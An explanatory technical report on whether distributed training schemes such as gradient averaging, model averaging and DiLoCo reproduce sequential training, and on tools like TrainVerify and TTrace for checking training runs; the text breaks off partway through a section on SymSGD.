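# Does distributed training reproduce sequential training, and can a distributed training run be verified?

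## How training is spread over machines, and four meanings of "the same model"

Distributed training trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, processes part of the data, and the workers combine their results either after every step or less often. Some ways of combining results reproduce what a single machine would have computed, up to rounding, while others produce a different model, often of similar quality.

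The difference matters to anyone who wants to check a training run from outside. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that customers and regulators have to trust a developer's account of which data went into a model, and that rival states may not trust each other's accounts at all. One remedy is for the developer to hand over a record of the run so that a checker can repeat some of the work and compare results. The checker first has to know which computation to repeat and how closely the results must match.

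Many large runs also divide the model, with different layers or slices of a matrix on different chips. In this report, a worker is any unit of hardware that holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. It may be one chip or a whole data centre that divides the model internally.

### One training step

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large language model. A loss function measures the model's errors on given examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a little the other way:

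w ← w − η g

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. With η = 0.1, a weight of 2.00 whose gradient is 0.5 becomes 1.95. The method is stochastic because it computes g from a random sample of the data, called a minibatch, rather than the whole dataset. A minibatch can still be large, and *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used minibatches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or about half a million tokens.

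Most large runs replace plain SGD with an optimizer that also uses earlier gradients. Momentum steps along a running combination of past gradients. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and uses it to scale each weight's step. These extra numbers are called the optimizer state. Two machines with equal weights and equal minibatches will take different steps if their optimizer states differ, so resuming a run exactly requires saving the optimizer state as well as the weights.

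### Four training schemes

In a distributed run, M workers each take K local steps per round, for R rounds, and each round ends with averaging across the workers. Each worker therefore takes KR steps, and together the workers compute MKR minibatch gradients.

Sequential SGD runs on one machine:

```
start from weights w
repeat for every step:
    draw a minibatch B
    g = gradient of the loss on B, at w
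    w = w − η g
```

Each step needs the weights that the previous step left, so the steps cannot run side by side.

Gradient averaging, which practitioners call data-parallel training, keeps the steps in sequence and divides the work inside each one:

```
every worker starts from the same weights w
repeat KR times:
    each worker m, in parallel:
        draw a minibatch B_m
        g_m = gradient of the loss on B_m, at w
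    g = (g_1 + ... + g_M) / M
    every worker: w = w − η g
```

The workers exchange gradients through an operation called All-Reduce, which returns the same average to all of them. *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025) describes this exchange as happening before the optimizer's update, so every worker makes the same update. *DreamDDP* (2025) notes that momentum and Adam's scaling terms also use the averaged gradients, which keeps the optimizer states alike too. *PyTorch Distributed* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a widely used version of the scheme, explicitly designed to give users the same model as training on one machine. The scheme remains the default for large language models, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). Its drawback is that all workers must communicate at every step.

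Model averaging, or local SGD, cuts the communication by a factor of K:

```
start from weights w
repeat for R rounds:
    each worker m, in parallel:
        w_m = w
        repeat K times:
            draw a minibatch B_m
            w_m = w_m − η × (gradient of the loss on B_m, at w_m)
    w = (w_1 + ... + w_M) / M
```

After its first local step, each worker computes gradients at weights that no other worker has. Li and colleagues decided against this design for PyTorch because it is not mathematically equivalent to processing all the data on one machine. They argue that momentum adds to the problem because each worker's optimizer receives different gradients, so the optimizer states gradually diverge.

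DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) adapts model averaging to language models. Each worker runs AdamW, and a second, "outer" optimizer treats the averaged change in the weights as if it were a gradient:

```
start from weights w, with outer momentum b = 0
repeat for R rounds:
    each worker m, in parallel:
        w_m = w
        repeat K times:
            draw a minibatch B_m
            update w_m by AdamW, with worker m's own optimizer state
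    Δ = w − (w_1 + ... + w_M) / M
    b = μ b + Δ
    w = w − η_out (μ b + Δ)
```

The last two lines are Nesterov momentum, which *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) also writes with an explicit buffer b. The constant μ sets how much of the past the buffer retains (Charles and colleagues use 0.9), and η_out is the outer learning rate. The order of these two lines matters because, if the step used the old value of b, μb + Δ would equal the new buffer and the step would be ordinary momentum. The workers also keep their AdamW states from one round to the next, so a DiLoCo run in progress consists of the shared weights, one outer buffer and M separate optimizer states.

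The main experiment of Douillard and colleagues used 8 workers (M = 8), each taking 500 steps per round (K = 500) for 128 rounds (R = 128). Each worker therefore took 64,000 steps. The workers communicated 128 times, whereas gradient averaging would have required an exchange at every step.

### Special cases and variants

Changing the settings can turn one scheme into another. With R = 1, model averaging becomes one-shot averaging, in which the workers train alone to the end and average once. With K = 1, it becomes gradient averaging if the optimizer is plain SGD, because averaging M weight vectors that have each moved one step from a common start is the same as taking one step along the average gradient. *Communication trade-offs for synchronized distributed SGD with large step size* (Patel and Dieuleveut, 2019) treats both extremes, and ordinary SGD on one machine, as cases of a single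 algorithm.

Model averaging is likewise a special case of DiLoCo. If the outer optimizer is plain SGD with η_out = 1, the outer step computes w − (w − average), which equals the average. DiLoCo with a single worker still applies outer momentum every K steps, so a developer who declares "DiLoCo on one worker" has declared a different procedure from sequential AdamW.

Federated averaging is model averaging in which each worker keeps its own data, which may differ in kind from the others' data. This setting arises when devices or institutions do not pool their records. *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?* (Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues, 2020) adds that only a few workers take part in each round and that the average weights workers unequally because their datasets differ in size.

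For a fixed budget of MKR minibatch gradients, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Run | Successive updates | Minibatches behind each update | Exchanges between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential SGD, small steps | MKR | 1 | 0 |
| Sequential SGD, large steps | KR | M | 0 |
| Gradient averaging | KR | M | KR |
| Model averaging | KR on each worker | 1 | R |
| "Minibatch SGD" in Woodworth and colleagues | R | KM | R |

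"Training on one machine" is therefore ambiguous. One machine can use the same data for many small steps or for fewer steps with larger minibatches, and the two generally end at different weights. Gradient averaging corresponds to the fewer steps with larger minibatches. The last row is a baseline from optimization theory, in which each of M workers computes K gradients per round without updating its weights, and all KM gradients are then used in one step.

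*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, describes a system in which a central program merges updates as soon as a minimum number of workers has reported. Slow or broken workers miss that merge, and each remaining worker's update counts in proportion to the tokens the worker has processed and to how many it processed per step. The final model weights therefore depend on which machines were late and when, so repeating a run requires a record of that schedule as well as the code, data and seeds.

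### Rounding

Computers store weights with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1, even though the computer follows the same rounding rules correctly in both cases.

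Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test that added the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling them each time. The exact sum is zero, but the test produced 102 different totals, all tiny. A training step contains an enormous number of such sums, including the sum of the M workers' gradients, which one communication library may add around a ring and another along a tree. A rounding difference is a difference between two honest executions that comes only from the order or precision of this arithmetic.

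Such differences can be deterministic. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got identical bits every time, but changing the number of rows processed together changed the values for a given row. Spreading a minibatch over more chips reduces the number of rows each chip processes together. Two runs with the same data and mathematics can therefore differ in their last digits because one used 8 chips and the other 16, even though each may give identical results when repeated on its own hardware.

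### Four senses of sameness

Given all this, two runs can give "the same model" in at least four senses:

1. Identical bits: every stored weight agrees to the last binary digit.
2. Close weights: the two sets of weights lie within a stated distance of each other.
3. Same distribution: the two procedures, each repeated with fresh randomness, produce every possible outcome with the same probability.
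4. Same score: the two models reach the same loss or the same benchmark result.

Close weights require a choice of yardstick. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, a tool that finds errors in distributed training programs, divide the difference between two arrays by the size of one of them. For weights this can mislead, because a short stretch of training moves them only slightly, and a trainer who did nothing at all would look close to one who did the work. Choi and colleagues divide by the distance travelled instead. If w₀ is the starting point of a stretch, w the claimed result and ŵ the recomputed one, their measure is

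‖ŵ − w‖ ÷ ½(‖ŵ − w₀‖ + ‖w − w₀‖).

It is 0 for a perfect match and 2, its maximum, for a trainer who skipped the work and submitted w = w₀.

The same-distribution sense applies to training procedures, not single runs. Training involves chance: random initial weights, random data order, and sometimes hardware whose arithmetic varies from run to run. Choi and colleagues therefore treat the result of an honest run as random even after the trainer has fixed the seeds. Testing whether two procedures produce the same distribution of models would take many complete runs of each. This is infeasible for large language models, so in practice the case for a shared distribution has to rest on mathematics or experiments with small models.

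Each sense is weaker than the one before it. If two procedures give identical bits for every seed, the distance between their weights is zero, and their distributions and scores are the same. If the weights are only within ε of each other for every seed, the distributions match up to shifts of at most ε, and the average losses differ by at most ε times the steepness of the loss. The argument is weaker with only one pair of runs, because a checker can't infer from a close match on one seed that the others match.

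None of these implications holds in reverse. Two runs of one program with different seeds share a distribution, but their weights may be far apart. Models with different weights can also have equal scores. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Different training procedures can lead to nearly equal losses too. Charles and colleagues trained models of 2.4 billion parameters and measured a loss of 2.326 with gradient averaging and 2.323 with DiLoCo on two workers, although the two procedures differ at every round. Even a program with an error can have a loss close to that of a correct one. Jiang and colleagues show a program that looked up the wrong word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) when it ran on several chips. Its loss took 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, to differ by 3%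 from that of a correct program.

### Which claim needs which sense

A trainer who promises that a model is as good as a reference model only needs to show that it gets the same score on tests the buyer cares about. A same-distribution result supports a claim about a method, for instance that moving from one data centre to four does not change the expected results of a run. It provides little evidence about how one particular model was trained, because that model is a single draw from the distribution.

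Claims about how a model was trained need the stricter meanings of "the same model". If a checker re-executes a run from a verified start and gets identical bits, then the recorded data and settings are enough to produce those weights. The start must be verified because, as Choi and colleagues observe, a cheating trainer could declare the finished weights to be the initial ones. Weights that are close but not identical are weaker evidence for the same claim, since swapping a few examples may shift the result by less than the accepted distance.

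The absence of hidden training steps is a separate claim. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust over training data, gives the example of a developer who trains on privately scraped data before training on the trust's. If rerunning the training from a verified start reproduces the final weights bit for bit, no extra step can have altered the result. If the weights only have to be close, a hidden step may escape detection. One plain SGD step moves the weights by η‖g‖, and if the accepted distance is larger than that, the step can go unnoticed unless later training magnifies its effect.

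### The declared run and the reference computation

The declared run is the run described in the record that the trainer submits, which gives the code, data order, random seeds, settings and schedule that the trainer says were used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls such information, together with snapshots of the weights, a training transcript. For a distributed run, the settings must include M, K, R, how the data is divided among workers, and how the averaging is done. The reference computation is the one whose result the checker compares with the trainer's.

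The declared run does not by itself settle whether the reference computation should be a sequential run on the same data or the declared distributed procedure, so this has to be decided first. Jiang and colleagues compare a distributed program with a trusted version on a single device. Choi and colleagues have the checker repeat the trainer's own procedure over selected stretches. The choice depends on which arithmetic the checker takes as correct rather than on the hardware, since one machine can carry out the declared procedure by working through the steps of M workers in turn and averaging at the end of each round.

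## Check a run that averages gradients at every step

Averaging gradients at every step is exactly equivalent to training on one machine for the same number of steps with M times as much data in each minibatch, so a checker can use ordinary one-machine training as the reference computation. The two runs match only if the program has no errors and the training meets a few conditions that common layers and settings violate.

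### Why the averages agree

Suppose a minibatch B holds Mb examples and each of the M workers takes b of them, its shard B_m. The loss on a set of examples is the average of the losses ℓ(w, x) on each example x, so worker m computes

g_m = (1/b) × (sum of ∇ℓ(w, x) over all x in B_m),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the weights. Averaging over the workers gives

(g_1 + ... + g_M) / M = (1/(Mb)) × (sum of ∇ℓ(w, x) over all x in B).

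The right-hand side is the gradient that one machine would compute on all of B. If that machine starts with the same weights and optimizer state, it takes the same step and ends with the same weights and state, so the two runs agree after every step. This holds for momentum and AdamW as well as plain SGD, as long as the optimizer uses only the averaged gradient.

In exact arithmetic, the gradient sum is the same whichever worker handles which example, so a record of the run has to specify the contents of each minibatch but not their assignment to workers. On real hardware, rounding still causes a difference. When *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) splits a batch into four shards for a small model, every averaged gradient matches the one-device gradient to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸.

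The checker can repeat a step on one chip, even if that chip can't process B all at once. The chip works through B in pieces, adds up the gradients and updates the weights only after the last piece, a technique called gradient accumulation. One worker's hardware takes roughly 512 times as long to repeat a step this way as 512 workers took to run it.

Averaging M gradients and taking one step gives different weights from taking M small-batch steps in succession. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w = 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and two training examples with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)². The gradients at w = 0 are −1 and −3. Two workers that average them get −2 and move to w = 0.2. One machine that takes the examples in turn moves first to 0.1, where the second gradient is −2.9, and then to 0.39. Doubling the learning rate of the averaged step brings it to 0.4 instead of 0.39,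 because the second small step starts from weights that the first has already changed. Taking the examples in the opposite order ends at 0.37. A checker who used small sequential steps as the reference would therefore reject an honest trainer.

### What breaks the equality

The derivation assumes that the shards are equal in size, that each example contributes its own term to the loss, and that the workers average their gradients before applying any nonlinear operation to them.

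Unequal shards are the most common problem in language models, where the loss is an average over tokens and texts differ in length. Suppose one worker has 100 tokens with a mean gradient of 1.0 and another has 300 tokens with a mean gradient of 2.0. The mean over all 400 tokens is (100 × 1.0 + 300 × 2.0) / 400 = 1.75. If each worker computes its own mean and the workers average the two, they get 1.5, because each token on the first worker counts three times as much as each token on the second.

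*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces this error to code written for pretraining. In pretraining, developers pack texts together so that every worker has the same number of tokens, which makes the average of the workers' averages correct. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses to prompts, counts only the response tokens, and their number differs between workers at almost every step. The paper lists the widely used fine-tuning frameworks OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl as having the bug, and reports a measurable improvement after fixing it.

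Gradient accumulation on one machine can introduce the same error if the program averages the means of the pieces. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on fine-tuning open language models, describes such a fault in the Transformers library and uses a summed loss instead, which weights all tokens equally. A one-machine reference run that splits the minibatch the way the workers did and averages the means will therefore also produce 1.5 and seem to confirm the distributed result.

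The usual fix is to add up losses and token counts over all workers before dividing. *SpecOPD* (2026), a method for training the small draft models that speed up text generation, does this while still averaging gradients across workers. Each worker multiplies its summed loss by M, the number of workers, and divides by the token count of all workers. In the example above, the workers then contribute 2 × 100/400 = 0.5 and 2 × 600/400 = 3.0, which average to 1.75. If each worker also accumulates gradients over several pieces per step, the program can take one average over all the pieces or average the pieces' averages, and the results generally differ. The declared run has to specify which denominator the program uses.

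Batch normalization breaks the equality even when shards are the same size. It subtracts the minibatch mean from each activation (an intermediate value in the network) and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one worker has activations 1 and 3, and another has 5 and 7. Each pair becomes −1 and 1 if the workers normalize separately, but the four values become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 if they are normalized together. Each example's loss depends on the other examples in its shard, so the total loss is not a sum of separate terms. Most language models avoid the problem by normalizing each token's activations separately.

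Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and two workers compute gradients of 3 and −1. Averaging them first gives 1, which needs no clipping. If each worker clips first, the gradients become 1 and −1, which average to 0, so the weight doesn't move.

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. One machine draws these choices from a single stream of random numbers, while M workers draw from M streams, so the same seed produces different choices. Independent streams still give the same distribution of results. But if every worker starts from the same seed, they all drop the same positions in their shards, and averaging their gradients removes less of the noise from dropout.

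Mixture-of-experts layers send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Some programs limit how many tokens each expert can process, and any surplus tokens skip it. Suppose the limit is 4 tokens for the whole minibatch, or 2 on each of two workers. If the first worker routes 4 tokens to an expert and the second routes none, the expert processes all 4 under the shared limit but only 2 under the separate limits.

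Each cause leaves a different pattern when a checker compares one distributed step with one step on a single machine:

| Cause | How it shows | What restores equality |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal shards | Activations agree, but gradients differ, by an amount that changes when examples move between workers | Divide by the token count of all workers |
| Batch normalization | Activations differ from the first such layer onward | Compute the mean and deviation over all workers |
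| Per-worker clipping | Steps agree until one worker's gradient exceeds the limit | Average first, then clip |
| Dropout streams | Activations differ at once, and agree when dropout is off | Derive each example's random choices from its place in the data, not from its worker |
| Expert capacity | A few tokens leave the layer with very different values, while the rest agree | Apply the limit, and the order of priority, to the whole minibatch |

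Some of these departures are deliberate. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) note in *TrainVerify* that many image-model programs normalize on each device separately to save communication, and that mixture-of-experts training often restricts each token to experts on a subset of machines. A checker can still reproduce such a run on one machine by processing the shards one at a time, each with its own statistics, limits and random stream. For such a run, the record must include which examples went to which worker.

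### Proving the plan: TrainVerify

Even with the right conditions, the program may contain mistakes. Lu and colleagues searched the change logs and issue pages of three training frameworks and counted 25 to 28 bugs in each that came specifically from dividing work among devices. One loss-scaling error in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, took months of discussion to identify. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes tools that compare test runs, which provide empirical evidence, from tools that formally prove equivalence. TrainVerify is a formal proof tool.

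It starts from two graphs of one complete training iteration. The logical graph describes the model as if one device ran it, and the parallel graph describes what every device computes and sends. The nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication, and the edges are tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between them. A record called lineage maps each logical tensor to the tensors that represent it on the devices. These may be copies, slices to join or partial sums to add.

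The two graphs are equivalent if, for every possible input, the parts combine into the logical tensor. TrainVerify writes this condition as algebra over real numbers and passes it to Z3, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. Z3 searches for an input for which the combined parts differ from the logical tensor. If none exists, the graphs are equivalent. If the workers never exchange their gradients, for example, each holds only a part of the total, and Z3 can return numbers that show the mismatch. Because the algebra uses real numbers, the check ignores rounding.

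A large model has too many operations for one such proof, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at tensors that have lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs match. The inputs to the first stage match by construction, and each stage's outputs are the next stage's inputs, so if every stage passes, the outputs of the whole iteration match. TrainVerify can check the stages in parallel because it assumes matching inputs for each one instead of waiting for the earlier proofs. If any stage fails, the whole proof fails.

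A single stage may still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors, a step called shape reduction. In a matrix product, every entry of the result comes from the same formula (multiply a row by a column and add), applied to different positions. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations of this kind, if two computations agree on a small tensor, they also agree on the full one. The positions that feed an output entry shift by a constant amount from one entry to the next, so checking the first two entries along each dimension is enough to establish the pattern for the rest. For sums, agreement on two numbers extends to any count by induction. Another solver step finds the smallest sizes that keep the shapes compatible and leave at least two terms in every sum, because a sum of one term wouldn't reveal an error in the addition. Operations that don't fit the pattern,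 such as looking up a word's embedding, need separate treatment.

Lu and colleagues verified plans for six models on a server with a 32-core processor and 1.34 terabytes of memory:

| Model | Workers (M) | Chips in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 16 | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 64 | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 16 | 128 | 0.4 |
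| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 16 | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 32 | 2,048 | 9.0 |

The first row is closest to the case in this section, since each of its 512 chips holds a whole copy of the model and the plan only has to combine their gradients. The other plans also divide the model itself, which creates more possible errors and more work for the solver. Shape reduction makes the time almost independent of the original tensor sizes, so the time grows mainly with the number of layers and parts. Even nine hours is short compared with a training run of several weeks.

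The team tested TrainVerify by recreating 14 real bugs from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed (another widely used framework) and nnScaler, the framework TrainVerify runs on. TrainVerify caught all 14, each within a minute. It also exposed new faults in nnScaler, including example code that split a text into pieces without splitting the matching position information, so each piece looked like the start of a new text.

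The proof assumes that the logical model is correct. Because nnScaler generates both graphs, a mistake in how it reads the model's code could appear in both and go undetected. The proof also assumes that the hand-written algebraic versions of about 40 operations are correct, and the current version reduces the optimizer to a simple local update. The proof doesn't cover the code that carries out each operation on the chip, the communication library, memory management or any rounding.

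A user can set TrainVerify to replace per-device batch normalization, a deliberate approximation, with the exact version before it checks the stage. The proof then shows that the plan would be equivalent with the exact version, but the run itself still uses the approximation. A checker who receives a passing result should therefore ask for a list of such replacements.

### Testing against a reference: TTrace

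Jiang and colleagues chose to run the actual program after considering and rejecting a symbolic proof. They argued that custom code for graphics chips makes complex distributed programs infeasible to trace, and that the resulting formulas can take too much computation to solve. TrainVerify overcomes the second problem for the plans in the table above. It avoids the first only by taking the plan from nnScaler's own graphs, so it doesn't directly apply to Megatron-LM, the framework TTrace works on, where developers write the parallel code by hand.

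TTrace gives a distributed program and a trusted single-device program the same initial weights and data, and runs each for one iteration. It records the tensors that enter and leave each part of the network, reassembles the pieces from different devices, and compares the results with the tensors from the single-device program. Reassembly can also reveal errors. For example, every worker should hold the same gradient after averaging, so if the copies conflict, an exchange is probably missing.

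For the rest TTrace needs a threshold that separates rounding from bugs. A fixed one works badly, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and different parts of a model use different precision. TTrace therefore measures how strongly this particular model amplifies small errors:

1. Run the reference program on an input X and record every tensor.
2. Add a random perturbation to X of about machine epsilon, the relative error of rounding one number in the format used, and run the reference again.
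3. For each tensor, compute the relative difference between the two runs, ‖A − B‖ ÷ ‖A‖, and base the threshold on it.
4. Run the distributed program on the original X and flag every tensor whose difference from the reference exceeds its threshold.

The perturbation simulates the rounding that a different order of arithmetic would cause. Jiang and colleagues support this with a theorem that if no layer amplifies small changes much, the expected relative error after L layers is at most about L times machine epsilon. They prove that transformer layers meet this condition with high probability under standard initial weights. Their bound for gradients also requires a numerically stable backward pass. The theory therefore covers the start of training, which suits a test of one iteration, but gives little information about how differences grow over thousands of steps.

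In the TTrace paper's measurements on models of up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of machine epsilon, while the two plotted bugs caused errors around 100 times machine epsilon. A bug in an early layer can affect every later layer, so TTrace can also overwrite each part's input with identical values in both programs, so that only the faulty part produces a different output.

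TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM and its companion library TransformerEngine. The team collected the known bugs from the projects' issue pages, and one of them was incorrect loss scaling in gradient averaging. The new bugs were in the latest stable releases and arose where the programs divided the model or the text among devices. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper. TTrace found the word-embedding bug in 54 seconds, whereas the loss took 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift by 3%.

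The reference has to fit on one device, so developers of very large models must test a smaller version and hope that the same bugs appear there. A pass also applies only to the model and configuration tested. But TTrace runs the real chip code and communication library, whereas TrainVerify assumes they work correctly.

How well any threshold works depends on how subtle the bugs are. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that compares one training step with the model's official code, run in 32-bit precision on an ordinary processor. The system flags a gradient whose relative error exceeds four times the measured noise. The noise is the larger of two differences, one between two runs of the same recipe and the other between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of the reference. In the calibration, steps without a known defect had errors of at most 3.44 times the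 noise, and defective steps that failed the test had errors of at least 4.35 times the noise. This gap is much narrower than in TTrace's two plotted cases, and a slightly weaker bug could fall inside it.

Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models. Thirty-two were silent, meaning the run continued with no error message and a falling loss. In one of these, some weights received eight times their proper gradient because the program summed it across devices twice. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the system's checks for stable training. They also warn against using another configuration of the same framework as the reference, since both configurations share the code for a new model and may share its faults.

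Some faults can also occur in training on a single device. Wen and colleagues describe a run that stored its weights in 16-bit precision and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding erased the update for 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed, while the loss looked normal. A single-device reference with the same settings would lose the same updates, so it would match the faulty run. Plumbline recomputes the optimizer's update in 64-bit precision to catch this fault.

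### Mistakes and deception

TrainVerify and TTrace look for mistakes by honest developers. Both check one iteration of a program that the developer supplies, and neither shows that the program produced a particular set of finished weights. A dishonest trainer could verify one plan and run another. The trainer could also run the verified plan on undisclosed data, because a proof that holds for every input doesn't restrict which inputs the trainer uses. TTrace's thresholds are based on random rounding, so someone could deliberately make a change small enough to stay below them and repeat it at every step.

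The tools still help an outside checker, because they remove an innocent explanation for a mismatch. Suppose a trainer declares an average over all tokens, but the program averages the workers' averages. The results will match if the checker re-executes the trainer's own code with the same workers and shards, because the bug recurs, but they will differ if the checker writes an independent one-machine version from the description. An honest trainer would then appear to have cheated. Testing the program against its description before training lets both sides find the discrepancy while it is easy to correct.

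## Calculate how far one round of model averaging departs from sequential steps

A round of model averaging ends at different weights from sequential SGD, even without bugs or rounding errors. For plain SGD, a second-order approximation estimates how large the difference is after one round and shows what causes it.

### Expanding a run of small steps

Suppose one machine takes two steps from weights w₀, on two different minibatches whose gradients at w₀ are g₁ and g₂. The first step ends at w₁ = w₀ − ηg₁. The second step uses the gradient at w₁, which differs from g₂ because the weights have moved. The Hessian H₂, the matrix of second derivatives of the second loss, gives the rate of that change, so the gradient at w₁ is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The two steps together end at

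w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the same expansion for n steps:

w_n ≈ w₀ − η Σ g_i + η² Σ_{i before j} H_j g_i.

In the first sum, every gradient is evaluated at the starting weights. The second has one term for each pair of steps, describing how the earlier step changes the later gradient. The remaining error is of order n³η³.

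In model averaging, each worker's result follows this formula for its own K minibatches. Averaging the M results gives

w_avg ≈ w₀ − (η/M) Σ g_i + (η²/M) Σ_{i before j, same worker} H_j g_i.

Averaging divides every remaining term by M, so the round moves about 1/M as far as MK sequential steps on the same minibatches. The pairs that span two workers are missing, because no worker's gradients depend on another worker's steps. With 8 workers and 500 local steps, as in the main DiLoCo experiment, 4,000 sequential steps would form 7,998,000 pairs, and 7,000,000 of those span two workers.

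A trainer can undo the shortening by adding the workers' changes instead of averaging them, which is equivalent to an outer learning rate of M. This restores everything except the pairs that span workers, but it's dangerous when the workers agree. Suppose K local steps take each of 8 workers halfway to the same minimum. Averaging also moves the model halfway, while running the 8 sets of steps in sequence would leave 1/256 of the distance. Adding the 8 changes moves the model four times the distance to the minimum, so it overshoots and ends three times as far from the minimum as it started.

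The second-order formula can't predict that outcome, because it holds only when the number of steps times η times the curvature of the loss is well below 1. If η times the curvature is 0.01, 4,000 steps give a product of 40. Smith and colleagues describe their own use of the formula over a full pass through the data as an extreme approximation. For a long round, the formula identifies the terms that averaging loses but gives little information about where the weights will end up.

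### A worked example

This example uses a model with one weight, w, and two training examples. The losses are ½(w − 0)² and ½ · 3 · (w − 4)², the starting weight is 2, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The gradients at the starting weight are 2 and −6. The Hessians are 1 and 3 for every value of w.

| Procedure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First loss, then second | 2 → 1.8 → 1.8 + 0.1 × 6.6 | 2.46 |
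| Second loss, then first | 2 → 2.6 → 2.6 − 0.1 × 2.6 | 2.34 |
| Sum of both updates | 2 − 0.2 + 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Average of both models | (1.8 + 2.6) / 2 | 2.20 |

The second-order terms account for the gaps between the first three rows. When the g₁ step comes first, the term is η²H₂g₁ = 0.01 × 3 × 2 = 0.06, which raises 2.40 to 2.46. When the g₂ step comes first, the term is η²H₁g₂ = 0.01 × 1 × (−6) = −0.06, which lowers 2.40 to 2.34. The formula is exact here because two steps on quadratic losses produce no higher-order terms.

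Most of the error in the average comes from moving only about half as far as sequential training does. On the distance measure of Choi and colleagues, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 means that the trainer did no work, the averaged model is 0.79 from the first sequential result, while the two sequential results are 0.30 apart. A smaller learning rate reduces the effect of order but does not correct this shortfall. With η = 0.01, the two orders end at 2.0406 and 2.0394, while the average ends at 2.02, still only half the distance.

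The shortening disappears if the reference computation is K steps of gradient averaging on the same minibatches. The first-order terms then agree, and the remaining difference between model averaging and gradient averaging is about

η² Σ_{s before t} [ avg(H_t g_s) − avg(H_t) × avg(g_s) ],

where s and t number the local steps and avg is the average over workers. The bracket is a covariance: it is zero if all workers have the same Hessian or the same gradient, and it grows as their data differ. With K = 1 there are no pairs and no difference, so 2.20 is also the result of gradient averaging. Now let each worker take a second step on its own loss. The workers reach 1.62 and 3.02, which average to 2.32, while two steps of gradient averaging go from 2 to 2.2 to 2.36. The formula predicts the gap of −0.04, as 0.01 × (−8 + 4). How such gaps build up or cancel over many rounds depends on the loss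 and on how the workers share the data.

### Sequential training depends on the order too

The two sequential results in the example differ by 0.12 although they use the same data, because the result of sequential training also depends on the order of the examples. More training doesn't remove the difference. If the machine keeps alternating between the two examples, starting each pass with the first, the weight after each pass settles at 3.24. If each pass starts with the second, it settles at 2.92. The combined loss is lowest at 3.

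In *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) treat each SGD step as a function and a training run as a composition of those functions. They explain that at a constant learning rate, the usual order generally leads to a distribution of weights rather than a single point, because the latest minibatches keep moving the weights. The workers in a distributed round have no natural order, so anyone who wants a sequential reference has to choose an order.

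When we average over all orders, each pair of minibatches contributes half of H_j g_i and half of H_i g_j, because every order has a reverse. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, point out that this combination is half the gradient of the inner product g_i · g_j. Sequential steps in random order therefore tend to move the weights towards places where the minibatch gradients point in similar directions. Model averaging has this effect only among minibatches on the same worker. In the example, the inner product happens to have zero slope at w = 2, so the mean of the two orders equals the plain sum, 2.40.

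Dandi and colleagues restore the average effect with GradAlign. The workers first share their average gradient, and each then computes a second gradient at slightly shifted weights. This needs about twice as many gradient computations but no Hessian. Because GradAlign imitates the average over orders, a checker can't use it to reproduce the weights from one particular order.

### Correcting for a different starting point: SymSGD

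Reproducing one chosen order requires more information from each worker. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent with Sound Combiners* (Maleki, Musuvathi and Mytkowicz, 2017) describes a method called SymSGD that provides this information. In parallel training, the second worker starts from w₀ rather than from where the first worker finished, as it would in sequential training, so its result needs a correction for the difference.

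Each worker computes its final weights as usual, along with a combiner matrix:

C = (I − ηH_K) ⋯ (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁),

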